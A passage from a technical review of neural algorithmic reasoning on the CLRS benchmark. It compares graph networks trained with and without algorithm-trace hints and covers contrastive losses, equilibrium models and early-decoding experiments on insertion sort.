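They instead set the number of steps by the size of the input, running the processor n times on a list of n elements and 5n times on a graph of n nodes. With this rule and the other two changes, the network scored about 91% on sorting. They then repeated the sorting experiment with the step counts of insertion sort, bubble sort, quicksort and heapsort. For this network, at least, the length of the trace hardly affected the score. The averages stayed between 89.7% and 91.1%, and separate training runs differed by much more.

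Mahdavi and colleagues used 32 steps for every task and every size. A fixed number is simple, but when messages pass only along the graph's own edges, information can travel at most 32 edges. Distances in the dense random graphs of CLRS-30 are much shorter than this, but a long chain would exceed the limit.

### Inputs that every algorithm treats alike

None of these changes gives the network any information about how to sort. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova found a way to add such information without choosing an algorithm.

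Their method starts with a class of algorithms that all solve the same problem. It divides the possible inputs into groups so that each algorithm in the class produces the same trace on every input in a group. A network that has learned any of these algorithms should treat two inputs from the same group alike at every step. Training can encourage this even when the steps are unknown.

For sorting, the class consists of the comparison sorts, which use the values only to check which of two elements is larger. The lists (5, 2, 8, 1) and (0.6, 0.3, 0.9, 0.1) belong to the same group. In both, the third element is the largest, followed by the first, the second and the fourth, so any comparison between two positions has the same result in both lists. Insertion sort and bubble sort proceed differently from each other, but each makes the same moves on both lists:

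| | First list | Second list |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 5, 2, 8, 1 | 0.6, 0.3, 0.9, 0.1 |
| Insertion sort, second element inserted | 2, 5, 8, 1 | 0.3, 0.6, 0.9, 0.1 |
| Insertion sort, third element inserted | 2, 5, 8, 1 | 0.3, 0.6, 0.9, 0.1 |
| Insertion sort, fourth element inserted | 1, 2, 5, 8 | 0.1, 0.3, 0.6, 0.9 |
| Bubble sort, first pass | 2, 5, 1, 8 | 0.3, 0.6, 0.1, 0.9 |
| Bubble sort, second pass | 2, 1, 5, 8 | 0.3, 0.1, 0.6, 0.9 |
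| Bubble sort, third pass | 1, 2, 5, 8 | 0.1, 0.3, 0.6, 0.9 |

"Same trace" here means the same sequence of relative orders, since the values themselves obviously differ.

Let X be the first list and X′ the second, and let f_t(X, i) be the hidden state of element i after step t. The first element is 5 in X and 0.6 in X′, so f_t(X, 1) should resemble f_t(X′, 1). If the loss rewarded only this resemblance, the network could satisfy it by giving every element the same hidden state. The loss therefore also penalises resemblance to the wrong elements. For element i at step t it is

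ℓ_t(i) = −log [ exp φ(f_t(X, i), f_t(X′, i)) / Σ_j exp φ(f_t(X, i), f_t(X′, j)) ]

where the sum runs over all elements j of X′. The similarity φ(x, y) is the inner product of g(x) and g(y), and g is a small neural network. A loss of this kind, which pulls matching items together and pushes others apart, is called contrastive. Training adds it to the loss on the answer:

L = L_out + w × Σ_t Σ_i ℓ_t(i)

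where w is a weight.

Suppose that after step 1 the hidden state of 5 has a similarity of 2 to the hidden state of 0.6, 1 to that of 0.3, and 0 to those of 0.9 and 0.1. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72, 1 and 1, so the fraction is 7.39 / 12.11, or 0.61, and the loss is 0.49. If all four similarities were equal, the fraction would be 1/4 and the loss 1.39. If training raises the similarity between 5 and 0.6 to 4 and leaves the others unchanged, the fraction rises to 0.92 and the loss falls to 0.08. A list of four elements gets four steps, so this pair contributes sixteen such terms, one for each element at each step.

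In their experiments, Rodionov and Prokhorenkova sampled, for each training list, one partner list whose elements were in the same relative order. Both lists came from the same distribution and had values between 0 and 1. The researchers suggest that partners from a different distribution might help the network learn more, because the values would differ more while the order stayed the same.

Hint-ReLIC, the method of Bevilacqua and colleagues, uses a similar loss but needs the trace to determine what is irrelevant at each step. The hint-free version applies to the whole hidden state at every step and doesn't favour any particular comparison sort. Insertion sort and bubble sort both satisfy it, and so could the one-round sorter described earlier, if its hidden states recorded only relative order. The hint-free loss does discourage methods such as bucket sort, which places elements by size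 instead of comparing them with one another.

The same idea works for minimum spanning trees, which connect all the nodes of a graph at the lowest total weight. Kruskal's algorithm goes through the edges from lightest to heaviest and adds each one that doesn't close a loop. Prim's algorithm grows a tree by repeatedly adding the lightest edge that reaches a new node. Both algorithms compare weights but never add them up, so changing the weights while keeping their order leaves every step the same.

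Grouping inputs by their answers would make the groups too broad, because two inputs can have the same answer without belonging to the same group. For example, if two edges are both too heavy to enter the tree, swapping their weights changes the order in which Kruskal's algorithm examines them but not the final tree.

The contrastive loss raised accuracy on sorting to nearly 99% but made almost no difference on spanning trees. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova think tasks with long chains of dependent steps need stronger guidance.

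### Why shortest paths are harder

Shortest-path algorithms add weights, so the order of the weights alone does not determine the trace. In the earlier three-node graph, a points to b because the route through b has a total weight of 1 + 2 = 3, while the direct edge from s has weight 5. If the direct edge's weight drops to 2.5, the three weights stay in the same order, but a now points to s because 2.5 is less than 3.

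Multiplying every weight by the same positive number leaves the result of every comparison unchanged. With weights of 50, 10 and 20, for example, the route through b has a total weight of 30, against 50 for the direct edge. But Rodionov and Prokhorenkova explain that the network learns very little from pairs of inputs that differ only by such a factor. Their processor uses layer normalisation, which rescales each vector to a standard mean and spread. This removes most of the factor's effect, so the network's representations of the two inputs are nearly identical even without the contrastive loss.

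More informative pairs exist. In the three-node graph, raising the weight-5 edge to 6 leaves the pointers unchanged in every round of Bellman-Ford. In a large graph, however, anyone building such a pair would have to make sure that the change preserves every step of every algorithm in the class. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova left this to future work.

### Running until nothing changes

All the step counts above come from outside the network. Another way to decide when to stop relies on the fact that, in many algorithms, further steps change nothing once the algorithm has found the answer. In the three-node example, the distances of s, a and b are 0, 3 and 1 after the second round of Bellman-Ford, and a third round gives the same numbers. A state that a step leaves unchanged is called a fixed point, or an equilibrium.

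Georgiev, Liò and Buffelli (2024), in *The Deep Equilibrium Algorithmic Reasoner*, trained networks to find such a state directly. Write H for the hidden states of all the nodes, x for the encoded inputs and P for the processor. The network's result is a state H* that satisfies

H* = P(H*, x)

The output decoder then turns H* into the answer. *Reversible Deep Equilibrium Models* (2025) explains that the simplest way to find H* is to start from zeros and apply P repeatedly until the state changes by less than a set tolerance. This is the ordinary processor loop with a different stopping rule. Georgiev and colleagues used a faster solver, Anderson's method, which combines several earlier states to better guess the next one.

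Training doesn't need to store the steps that led to H*. Differentiating both sides of the equation with respect to the processor's weights θ gives

dH*/dθ = (∂P/∂H) × dH*/dθ + ∂P/∂θ

and therefore

dH*/dθ = (I − ∂P/∂H)⁻¹ × ∂P/∂θ

where I is the identity matrix and the derivatives on the right are taken at H*. As a one-number example, let P(h) = 0.5h + θ. The fixed point is h* = 2θ, so its derivative is 2, and the formula gives 1 / (1 − 0.5), which is also 2. The memory this takes stays the same however many iterations the solver needed.

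Hints don't fit this design well because one iteration of the solver need not correspond to one step of the reference algorithm, so it isn't obvious when to compare a hidden state with the trace. Georgiev and colleagues therefore trained on final answers only.

Georgiev and colleagues tested Bellman-Ford, Floyd-Warshall, strongly connected components and sorting. The equilibrium network did about as well as an ordinary hint-free network with the same processor on the two shortest-path algorithms, and much better on sorting. Once they loosened the stopping rule, it was also faster on sorting, taking 0.05 seconds per list against 1.46 seconds for the ordinary network. On Bellman-Ford, it took about twice as long as the ordinary network. They conjecture that the equilibrium network learned some form of parallel sorting, but they did not examine its computation.

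A solver could in principle stop before information from the source has reached a distant node. In these experiments, the only task on which the solver used fewer iterations than the reference algorithm had steps was sorting, where every node exchanges messages with every other.

Nothing guarantees that a trained processor has a fixed point, that the solver will find it, or that the fixed point encodes the right answer. Georgiev and colleagues added a training penalty that makes the processor more stable around its fixed point. The ICLR blog post *Deep Equilibrium Models For Algorithmic Reasoning* reports only partial success with the same idea, which was difficult to make work robustly across all algorithms. Even so, the fixed-point approach has spread beyond graph networks. *Fixed-Point Reasoners* (ArXivIQ, 2026) describes a transformer that applies its layers in a loop and stops when the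 loop converges to a fixed point.

Requiring an equilibrium also doesn't determine which algorithm the network learns. The requirement applies only to the final state, and insertion sort and bubble sort both stop changing the list once it is sorted.

### Help from a related algorithm's trace

Sometimes a trace is available for a similar algorithm. Xhonneux, Deac and colleagues (2021), in *How to transfer algorithmic reasoning knowledge to learn new algorithms?*, trained networks on Dijkstra's algorithm without its trace and used the trace of Prim's algorithm to help. Both algorithms keep a number called a key for every node. They repeatedly select the remaining node u with the smallest key and then update each remaining neighbour v:

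- Prim: key_v = min(key_v, w_uv)
- Dijkstra: key_v = min(key_v, key_u + w_uv)

In Prim's algorithm the key is the weight of the lightest edge from v to the tree, and in Dijkstra's it is the shortest distance to v found so far. The two updates differ by a single addition.

Xhonneux and colleagues also studied a harder pair of algorithms. The one with traces finds the widest path, meaning the path whose narrowest edge is as wide as possible. The one without traces finds the most reliable path, which requires the network to approximate multiplication.

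Without a trace, the network has no target for which node to select next. Xhonneux and colleagues had it sample its choices using a method that lets gradients pass through. They ran it ten times on each input and trained only on the run with the lowest loss. They still gave the network the correct number of steps.

They first tried the usual methods for reusing a trained network. One was to train the processor on Prim's trace, then freeze its weights while a new encoder and decoder learned Dijkstra's algorithm. Another let the processor's weights keep changing. A third ran a frozen processor alongside a new one and added their outputs.

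All three alternatives to training from scratch made the predicted predecessors less accurate. On graphs of 100 nodes, five times the training size, the simpler of two network designs got 19% of the predecessors in Dijkstra's algorithm wrong when trained from scratch. It got 31% wrong with two processors, 39% when the weights could change and 61% with frozen weights.

Training on both algorithms at once worked better. The two tasks shared a processor, and the loss covered every step of the traced algorithm but only the final answer of the other. The improvement was largest for the most reliable path. On graphs of 100 nodes, a more flexible network with a separate encoder for each task got 76% of the predecessors wrong when it trained on answers alone. Joint training with the widest-path trace reduced this to 27%, not far from the 17% error with the most-reliable-path trace itself. For Dijkstra's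 algorithm, the effect on predecessors was unclear because the error fell in the flexible network but rose in the simpler one, and varied widely in both.

Xhonneux and colleagues suggest that a processor trained on one algorithm is a poor starting point for learning another, even when the two seem similar. Once training on the new task begins, nothing keeps the weights close to a solution that works on large graphs. In joint training, however, the processor must keep performing the traced algorithm throughout.

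Their experiments also show that a network can give many right answers without computing the right quantities. The final answer here included both distances and predecessors. On graphs of 100 nodes, the simpler network trained on Dijkstra's answers alone got 81% of the predecessors right, but the mean squared error of its distances was about 3 × 10¹⁶, even though no true distance in these graphs could exceed 51. Xhonneux and colleagues concluded that the network had found "an alternative way of reasoning".

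The numbers don't quite support that conclusion. Choosing a predecessor requires only a comparison between routes, so a network could follow Dijkstra's method with greatly inflated distances and still choose correctly, as long as it inflated them all in a similar way. Joint training with Prim's trace brought the distances much closer to Dijkstra's, reducing the mean squared error to 126 in the simpler network and from about 8,500 to 2.9 in the flexible one, but it did not reliably improve the predecessors.

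## Accuracy with and without hints

Researchers measure what hints contribute by training the same network with and without a loss on the hints, then comparing its accuracy on larger inputs. In most such comparisons since 2022, hint-free networks have matched or beaten networks trained on hints in the ordinary way. There are exceptions, notably DFS. Removing the hints also often changes other parts of the training.

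### The first baselines

In 2022, Mahdavi and colleagues compared training with and without hints on all thirty CLRS tasks, using three processors. One passes messages between every pair of nodes and takes the maximum. The second, a pointer graph network (PGN), also takes the maximum but uses only edges that come from the input or the hints. The third replaces the maximum with attention. Each score is the average of three training runs with different random seeds.

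| Processor | Average with hints (%) | Average without hints (%) | Tasks where hints did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, maximum | 51.0 | 60.0 | 8 of 30 |
| PGN | 52.3 | 57.0 | 10 of 30 |
| Attention | 44.7 | 49.5 | 14 of 30 |

Without hints, the attention network improved on about as many tasks as it got worse on, but its average rose because the gains outweighed the losses. PGN also did better without hints, even though hints supply the only edges along which it can pass messages between nodes when a task has no input graph, as in sorting.

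The hint scores come from the first CLRS baselines. Ibarz and colleagues later raised accuracy with hints by more than 20 points, and the largest gap in the table is 9 points. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence against an early way of training on hints than against hints in general.

### Five ways of training one processor

In 2023, Rodionov and Prokhorenkova compared five ways of training Triplet-GMPNN, the stronger processor that Ibarz and colleagues built. They used eighteen tasks at the benchmark's usual sizes and averaged the results over five runs.

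In the table below, "plain hints" is the method of Ibarz and colleagues, and "improved hint-free" is Rodionov and Prokhorenkova's version, which restores the feedback loop. The last column adds the contrastive loss, which applies to only some tasks.

| Task | Plain hints | Hint-ReLIC | Standard hint-free | Improved hint-free | With contrastive loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting (four algorithms) | 32–80 | 93–95 | 69–81 | 90.7 | 98.7 |
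| Binary search | 74.6 | 89.7 | 93.2 | 85.3 | 87.1 |
| Strongly connected components | 38.5 | 76.8 | 57.6 | 66.4 | – |
| Bellman-Ford | 96.7 | 95.5 | 93.3 | 95.3 | – |
| Spanning tree (Prim) | 87.6 | 88.0 | 85.3 | 85.7 | 85.2 |
| Floyd-Warshall | 46.5 | 72.2 | 40.8 | 42.2 | – |
| DFS | 39.7 | – | 33.9 | 34.5 | – |

The improved hint-free network beat plain hints on 14 of the 18 tasks. Sorting accounts for four of those tasks, because the hint-trained networks learned four sorting algorithms, and each was compared with the same hint-free result. The improved hint-free network beat all four, so counting sorting once makes the total 11 of 15. Even the standard hint-free network beat plain hints on 12 of the 18 tasks.

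Hint-ReLIC, which uses the trace to teach the network what to ignore, was harder to beat. It scored higher than the improved hint-free network on 14 of the 17 tasks that have both results, though by less than a point on three of those. Adding the contrastive loss put the hint-free network ahead on sorting and left Hint-ReLIC ahead on ten tasks. Its largest lead was 30 points, on Floyd-Warshall. Hint-ReLIC has no score for DFS because Bevilacqua and colleagues had already solved that task perfectly with a simpler technique.

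The trace may not account for all of these leads, since Hint-ReLIC also trains on altered copies of each input. On sorting, the contrastive loss works even better without a trace.

### The same computation with a different loss

In 2023, Minder and colleagues tested three processors with and without hints on the six algorithms of SALSA-CLRS, with five runs of each. The processors were PGN, a graph isomorphism network (GIN), which adds up each node's own vector and its combined messages, and a recurrent design called RecGNN. Their networks decode hints only to compute the loss and never feed them back. The two versions of each network therefore perform the same computation, whereas in the standard CLRS comparison, removing hints also removes the feedback loop. But the hints serve only as extra targets, and the network cannot use its own predictions as a record of the current state.

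The next table shows results on random graphs of 160 nodes, ten times the largest training size. Each cell gives the score without hints, then the score with hints. Most scores are the percentage of nodes with the right answer. Maximal independent set is scored by F1; such a set has no edges between its nodes, and no other node can be added to it. Eccentricity, the distance from the source to the farthest node, is scored by the percentage of graphs with the right distance.

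| Algorithm | GIN | PGN | RecGNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFS | 99.3 / 95.1 | 99.5 / 99.6 | 99.5 / 99.3 |
| DFS | 19.7 / 20.0 | 29.9 / 26.9 | 18.7 / 13.5 |
| Dijkstra | 84.3 / 53.3 | 97.2 / 92.0 | 76.0 / 25.0 |
| Maximum spanning tree | 77.6 / 49.5 | 84.6 / 75.6 | 66.6 / 25.7 |
| Maximal independent set | 51.7 / 29.4 | 98.9 / 98.7 | 78.5 / 74.4 |
| Eccentricity | 72.3 / 26.1 | 100 / 100 | 75.0 / 95.8 |

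Hints lowered accuracy on Dijkstra's algorithm and spanning trees for all three processors, mainly on larger graphs. At 16 nodes, PGN found 99.6% of the predecessors in Dijkstra's algorithm without hints and 99.3% with them. At 80 nodes, it found 98.6% without hints and 94.2% with them. The gap was wider for whole graphs of that size, where the network trained without hints solved 38% completely and the one trained with hints solved 3%.

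Hints did help in some cases. They raised RecGNN's accuracy on eccentricity, and on random graphs of 1,600 nodes they raised PGN's from 65% to 83%. The reference algorithm for eccentricity comes from distributed computing and works by passing messages between neighbours, so its trace may suit a graph network unusually well.

On DFS, hints raised PGN's accuracy at 16 nodes from 74% to 82% and RecGNN's from 33% to 48%. At 80 nodes, both networks did better without hints, but every network scored 0.0% on whole graphs, with or without hints.

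### FloydNet and the highest scores

*FloydNet* (2026) compares training with and without hints on a much more accurate network. Hints raised accuracy on six tasks by 2 to 25 points, lowered it on eight, and changed it by no more than half a point on seven. The hint-trained network ran out of memory on the other nine. The table lists all six gains and the four largest losses.

| Task | With hints (%) | Without hints (%) |
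|---|---|---|
| DFS | 100.0 | 75.1 |
| Longest common subsequence | 95.7 | 86.1 |
| Optimal binary search tree | 82.9 | 74.5 |
| Matrix-chain order | 91.5 | 85.2 |
| Maximum subarray | 86.2 | 80.6 |
| Activity selection | 95.3 | 93.4 |
| Segment intersection | 79.1 | 99.9 |
| Quickselect | 52.6 | 80.3 |
| Floyd-Warshall | 64.2 | 96.2 |
| Binary search | 24.7 | 94.5 |

FloydNet's average of 96.64% on CLRS-30 combines scores from networks trained with and without hints. It uses the hint-trained network's score for at least ten of the thirty tasks, including the six that gained from hints. Using the hint-free score for every task gives about 94.8%. Hints therefore add about two points to the average, nearly all from those six tasks.

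Mohsenvand's network, which has the highest published average, trained without hints. M-ReNAR, the masking method of Huang and colleagues, is a recent network that uses hints on every task, and it scored about nine points lower. Its score is somewhat inflated because Huang and colleagues tried five masking shares and reported the best result. The score is also an average over hints, so the comparison is rough. Still, hints are not necessary for a high average on this benchmark. The nine-point difference does not measure the effect of hints, though, because the best hint-free networks differ from M-ReNAR in many other ways.

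### What else changed along with the hints

Network depth is the most obvious confound in FloydNet's results. Predicting hints takes extra memory, so the hint-trained networks had 8 layers, while the hint-free ones had between 32 and 80. The number of weights grows from 20 million at 8 layers to 73 million at 32 and 144 million at 64. In separate experiments on the travelling salesman problem, deeper versions of FloydNet did better on inputs larger than those in training.

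The large losses on binary search and Floyd-Warshall may therefore come partly from the smaller network, and *FloydNet* draws no general conclusion against hints. The six gains are stronger evidence, since the hint-trained network had at most a quarter as many layers.

Rodionov and Prokhorenkova compare networks that run for different numbers of steps. On the 64-node test graphs, their improved network takes 320 steps, whereas the hint-trained network takes as many as the reference algorithm, which is only a few steps for BFS on a dense graph. They checked the effect of the step count only on sorting, where it hardly mattered, so extra computation could explain part of the gains on graph tasks.

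More steps do not always help, though. On binary search, the standard hint-free network scored 93% and the improved one 85%. The reference algorithm needs only about six steps to search 64 elements, while the improved network takes 64 steps. Other changes between the two versions could also explain the lower score.

The amount of training data can matter as much as the hints. When FloydNet trained on an unlimited supply of new examples instead of the benchmark's fixed set, its average score rose from 90.1% to 96.6%, and its score on one string-matching task rose from 27% to 99%. The standard dataset that Mahdavi and colleagues describe has only 1,000 training examples per task and 32 test inputs. The first baselines did not show the benefit that might be expected from hints when examples are scarce, even though hints provide many more targets per example.

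Results also vary widely between training runs. The improved hint-free network's 90.7% on sorting has a standard error of 8.2 points. With five runs, that implies a standard deviation of about 18 points, so at least one run probably went badly. The hint-trained quicksort network varied even more, with a standard deviation of about 26 points. The contrastive network's 98.7% has a standard error of only 1.1 points, so its advantage over plain hints on sorting is one of the more secure results in the table. The differences of a point or two on spanning trees are too small to interpret.

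Some of this variation may depend on when training stops. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova stopped a run when its accuracy on 16-element validation inputs no longer improved. But Mahdavi and colleagues had found that a hint-free network's accuracy on large graphs in the bridges task rose from about 30% to over 90% after its validation accuracy was almost perfect. Stopping based only on accuracy on small inputs could therefore end one run before such a rise and another after it, with or without hints.

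The reported accuracy of the hint-trained baseline varies from paper to paper. For Triplet-GMPNN on DFS, Rodionov and Prokhorenkova report 39.7%, Huang and colleagues about 60%, and *FloydNet* 100%. For heapsort, Rodionov and Prokhorenkova report 32% and *FloydNet* 49%. On DFS, a new hint-free network can therefore look much better or much worse than one trained with hints, depending on which published figure it is compared with. Comparisons within one paper are safer because the software and test inputs are more likely to be the same.

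### Which algorithms benefit

Hints lower accuracy most on tasks that a graph network could solve in a few parallel rounds but whose traces are sequential. In binary search, the reference algorithm repeatedly halves the range that might contain the target, whereas a graph network can compare all the elements with the target at once. Plain hints lowered Triplet-GMPNN's accuracy on this task by 19 points relative to its standard hint-free version, and they lowered FloydNet's by 70 points. Depth may explain some of FloydNet's loss, but it does not explain Triplet-GMPNN's.

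Sorting fits the same pattern, because one round is enough in principle. FloydNet scored 100% without hints on all four sorting tasks. The hint-trained version fit in memory only for insertion sort, where it scored 99.5%.

BFS already has a parallel trace. Hints changed accuracy by less than a point in Triplet-GMPNN, FloydNet, and two of the three networks that Minder and colleagues tested on random graphs of 160 nodes. The third, GIN, scored four points lower with hints, but its accuracy varied by more than that across hint-trained runs.

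For Dijkstra's and Prim's algorithms, Triplet-GMPNN with plain hints and the improved hint-free version scored within four points of each other on the benchmark's test graphs. FloydNet's two versions scored within two points of each other. The large accuracy losses on these algorithms appear on the sparser SALSA-CLRS graphs.

The evidence for hints is strongest on DFS, where each move depends on all the earlier ones. FloydNet gained 25 points from hints, and the reconstruction method of Huang and colleagues, which also trains on hints, raised Triplet-GMPNN's accuracy from about 60% to nearly 100%. No hint-free version of Triplet-GMPNN in the comparison by Rodionov and Prokhorenkova got above 35%.

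Hints also raised FloydNet's accuracy by 6 to 10 points on longest common subsequence, optimal search tree and matrix-chain order, which are dynamic programs that fill in a table whose later entries depend on earlier ones. Other improvements may replace hints on such tasks. With a training set of 100,000 examples, Mahdavi and colleagues raised a hint-free network's accuracy on matrix-chain order from 81% to 92% by randomising the position numbers. That is as high as FloydNet's score with hints.

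Floyd-Warshall is an exception. Triplet-GMPNN did better with hints, especially with Hint-ReLIC, while FloydNet did 32 points worse. FloydNet's processor may be one reason. To update its vector for a pair of nodes (i, k), it combines the vectors for (i, j) and (j, k) for every third node j. The Floyd-Warshall algorithm combines distances in the same arrangement, so a network with this structure built in has less to learn from the trace. The difference in depth could also account for much of FloydNet's drop in accuracy.

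### One kind of test graph

All these patterns depend on the graphs used for testing. On DFS, FloydNet does better with hints at 64 nodes, where it scores perfectly, but worse on random graphs of 160 nodes, where it finds 26% of the parents with hints and 61% without. For Prim's spanning-tree algorithm, both versions score 99.7% on the benchmark's 64-node test, but at 160 nodes the hint-free network scores 98% and the hint-trained one 39%.

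Nodes in the benchmark's larger graphs also have more neighbours than nodes in its training graphs. A typical node has about 32 neighbours in a graph of 64 nodes, roughly four times as many as in a graph of 16. A drop in accuracy could come from the extra nodes, the extra neighbours or both. Mahdavi and colleagues, who used only hint-free networks, separated the two effects with graphs in which every node has the same number of neighbours.

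One test doubled the number of nodes from 16 to 32 and kept four neighbours per node. Another kept 32 nodes and doubled the neighbours per node from four to eight. The DFS network found 82% of the parents in the first test and 99% in the second, so size was its main difficulty. The network for Prim's algorithm showed the opposite pattern, with 95% in the first test and 86% in the second. A single score on graphs that are both larger and denser can't distinguish these weaknesses.

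The benefit of hints can also depend on the kind of graph. In the SALSA-CLRS tests at 1,600 nodes, PGN's scores for the maximal independent set are almost equal on random graphs, at 97.3% without hints and 97.4% with them. On small-world graphs of the same size, it scores 86% without hints and 96% with them.

The bridges task has a different problem, because a network can score well on it with the wrong rule, as Mahdavi and colleagues found with their pairs of clustered graphs. In Rodionov and Prokhorenkova's comparison, every version of Triplet-GMPNN, with or without hints, scored between 94% and 99% on bridges. Those scores come from the same kind of benchmark graph, so they do not show whether any version would pass Mahdavi and colleagues' harder test.

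## When the answer appears inside the network

Accuracy cannot distinguish a network that runs insertion sort from one that sorts in a single round, but the hidden states between the first and last steps can help. The simplest way to examine them is early decoding, which applies the output decoder to the hidden state after every step instead of only the last. This doesn't alter the run, and the provisional answers show when the final answer becomes readable.

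The decoder can be applied at every step without new training because the hidden state always has the same shape. But it was trained only on the final hidden state, so the results support only limited conclusions.

### What insertion sort would look like

Early decoding should be compared with how much of the final answer would be in place at each step if the network followed insertion sort. *The CLRS-Text Algorithmic Reasoning Language Benchmark* (2024), which converts the CLRS benchmark's traces into text for language models, gives the insertion sort trace for the list 5, 2, 4, 3, 1. In the table below, each element points to the one on its left, and the first element points to itself.

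| After step | List | Pointers that match the final answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (start) | 5, 2, 4, 3, 1 | 0 of 5 |
| 1 | 2, 5, 4, 3, 1 | 0 of 5 |
| 2 | 2, 4, 5, 3, 1 | 1 of 5 |
| 3 | 2, 3, 4, 5, 1 | 3 of 5 |
| 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 5 of 5 |

Most pointers reach their final value late in the sort. An element gets its final pointer only once both it and its final predecessor are in the sorted part of the list. In a long list in random order, when half of the elements are in the sorted part, the chance of this is about one half times one half, so only about a quarter of the pointers are final. If a network followed the trace, its share of final pointers would therefore rise slowly at first and steeply towards the end.

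Whole lists finish even later. The last insertion leaves the list unchanged only if the last element is the largest, which happens one time in sixteen for a random list of 16 elements.

### Two experiments on insertion sort

Rodionov and Prokhorenkova trained networks on insertion sort with and without hints. On lists of 64 elements, they decoded each network's pointers after every step and measured the share that already matched its own final prediction. In the hint-free network, almost all pointers matched it within the first steps. The hint-trained network changed its pointers in a more sequential order.

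The result for the hint-trained network depends on which decoder is used for the test. The network has two that can produce pointers, the hint decoder and the output decoder, and Rodionov and Prokhorenkova plot a curve for each. One curve has the sequential pattern, while the other shows that the network has difficulty connecting its intermediate pointers with its final output. Their discussion does not state which decoder produced which curve.

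If the sequential curve comes from the output decoder, the answer itself becomes readable gradually, which would be good evidence that hints slow the computation down. The same curve from the hint decoder would be much less surprising, because the hint loss penalises that decoder for outputting results before the trace reaches them, even when the hidden state already contains the whole answer.

Agreement with the final prediction also doesn't mean that a pointer is correct. In Rodionov and Prokhorenkova's main comparison, the hint-trained network placed about 75% of the pointers correctly on insertion sort. A wrong pointer that appears at step 2 and never changes still counts as settled.

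Mylonas and Spyropoulos used a stricter criterion. They trained the official CLRS baseline on insertion sort with hints for 1,000 training steps and recorded the output loss and the hint loss separately. The output loss fell quickly, but the hint loss fluctuated strongly and barely declined. The accuracy of a representative hint stayed low at all 15 steps of the trace.

They then applied the output decoder early to 64 lists of 16 elements and counted the lists that it decoded as fully sorted.

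| Processor step | Lists decoded as fully sorted | Reference runs that had reached the sorted list |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 of 64 | 0 |
| 3 | 13 of 64 | 0 |
| 4 | 32 of 64 | 0 |
| 10 | 52 of 64 | 0 |
| 14 | – | 5 |
| 15 | – | 64 |

The reference column is close to the number expected by chance, which is one list in sixteen, or four early finishers among 64. The network's column is far from anything insertion sort could produce, because after four steps the algorithm has sorted only the first five elements of the list.

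Mylonas and Spyropoulos call this pattern "rush-to-output", in which the network computes its final answer as early as possible and the trace becomes secondary. They interpret it as a shortcut, and it led them to build an insertion-sort model that can pass only discrete states from one step to the next.

### Why the two results seem to disagree

In the first experiment, hints make a network more sequential. In the second, a network trained on hints has sorted half of its lists by step 4. But the experiments differ in almost every respect.

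| | Rodionov and Prokhorenkova | Mylonas and Spyropoulos |
|---|---|---|
| Length of test lists | 64 | 16 |
| Training steps | Up to 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Processor | Triplet-GMPNN | Not specified |
| Decoder for the hint-trained network | Hint or output, depending on the curve | Output |
| What they count | Pointers equal to the final prediction | Fully sorted lists |
| Hint-free network for comparison | Yes | No |

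Training length is probably the most important difference. After 1,000 steps, the network of Mylonas and Spyropoulos had hardly begun to predict its hints, so its behaviour is weak evidence about a network that has learned them. The rush to the answer may occur only early in training. The sorted order is one fixed target that a few rounds of messages can reach, whereas the hints require a different partly sorted list at every step, so the network could plausibly learn the answer first and the trace later. Repeating the early decoding after 10,000 steps would show whether the rush persists.

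List length also matters, because neighbours in sorted order are closer together in longer lists. With values spread evenly between 0 and 1, they are about 0.06 apart in a list of 16 and about 0.015 apart in a list of 64. A network that first orders the elements roughly and then separates the close ones could appear finished at step 4 on short lists but still be changing pointers much later on long ones. This gradual refinement would resemble a sequential algorithm on a curve that shows only how many pointers have settled. In insertion sort, however, only pointers among the first t + 1 elements should follow the sorted order after step t, so checking which pointers settle at each step could distinguish the two.

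The different criteria hide some of the disagreement. A list of 16 counts as sorted only if all 16 pointers are right. If errors were independent and each pointer had about a 96% chance of being right, half of the lists of 16 would count as sorted, but only about 6% of lists of 64 would. By Rodionov and Prokhorenkova's measure, then, Mylonas and Spyropoulos's network would have most of its pointers in place by step 4, much like a hint-free network. Mylonas and Spyropoulos trained no hint-free network for comparison, so their results can't show whether the hints delayed the answer.

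Both experiments point to a weak connection between the trace and the answer. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova suggest that a network may treat the hints as a task unrelated to the output. In the other experiment, the output decoder worked well on the hidden states, but the hint decoder worked badly.

Bevilacqua and colleagues suggest that a likely reason is recall, which gives the network the input again at every step. They think recall contributes more to the final answer than the hints do. It would also let the network work out the sorted order directly from the input while its hint decoder produces something else.

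Veličković and colleagues describe hints as targets that a network should be able to predict if it reasons similarly to the reference algorithm. A network that predicts them poorly is therefore probably not following the algorithm's trace, whatever its final score. But good hint predictions would not prove that the network uses the trace to produce its answer, which might come from another part of the hidden state.

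### How one round could sort a list

The one-round sorter from the first section shows that very few steps can be enough in principle. The construction below illustrates this with one set of messages that would work. It is not a finding about any trained network.

Take the list 5, 2, 8, 1 and let every element send a message to every other. Each element has to find the largest element smaller than itself. If x_u is the value of the sender and x_v the value of the receiver, let the message be

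m_uv = x_u − 10 × max(0, x_u − x_v)

A smaller element thus sends its own value, while a larger one sends a number far below it. The receiver keeps the maximum.

| Receiver | From 5 | From 2 | From 8 | From 1 | Maximum | Points to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | – | 2 | −22 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | −25 | – | −52 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 5 | 2 | – | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | −35 | −8 | −62 | – | −8 | 1 (itself) |

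The output decoder then makes each element point to the element whose value is nearest to the maximum it received. Element 1 received −8, and the nearest value to −8 is 1, so it points to itself, as the benchmark requires of the smallest element. The pointers give the order 1, 2, 5, 8.

The method can fail when two values are close. In the list 5, 2, 5.1, 1, the message from 5.1 to 5 is 5.1 − 1 = 4.1. This exceeds the correct message, 2, and the value nearest to 4.1 is 5, so 5 wrongly points to itself. Replacing the factor 10 with 100 fixes the error for this list, but a closer pair would cause it again.

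A perfect one-round sorter would have all 64 lists sorted after the first step. Mylonas and Spyropoulos's baseline had five lists sorted at step 2 and half of the 64 at step 4, so it was slower than a one-round sorter but much faster than insertion sort. It might have used several rounds to separate close values, or done something else.

### What an early decoder cannot prove

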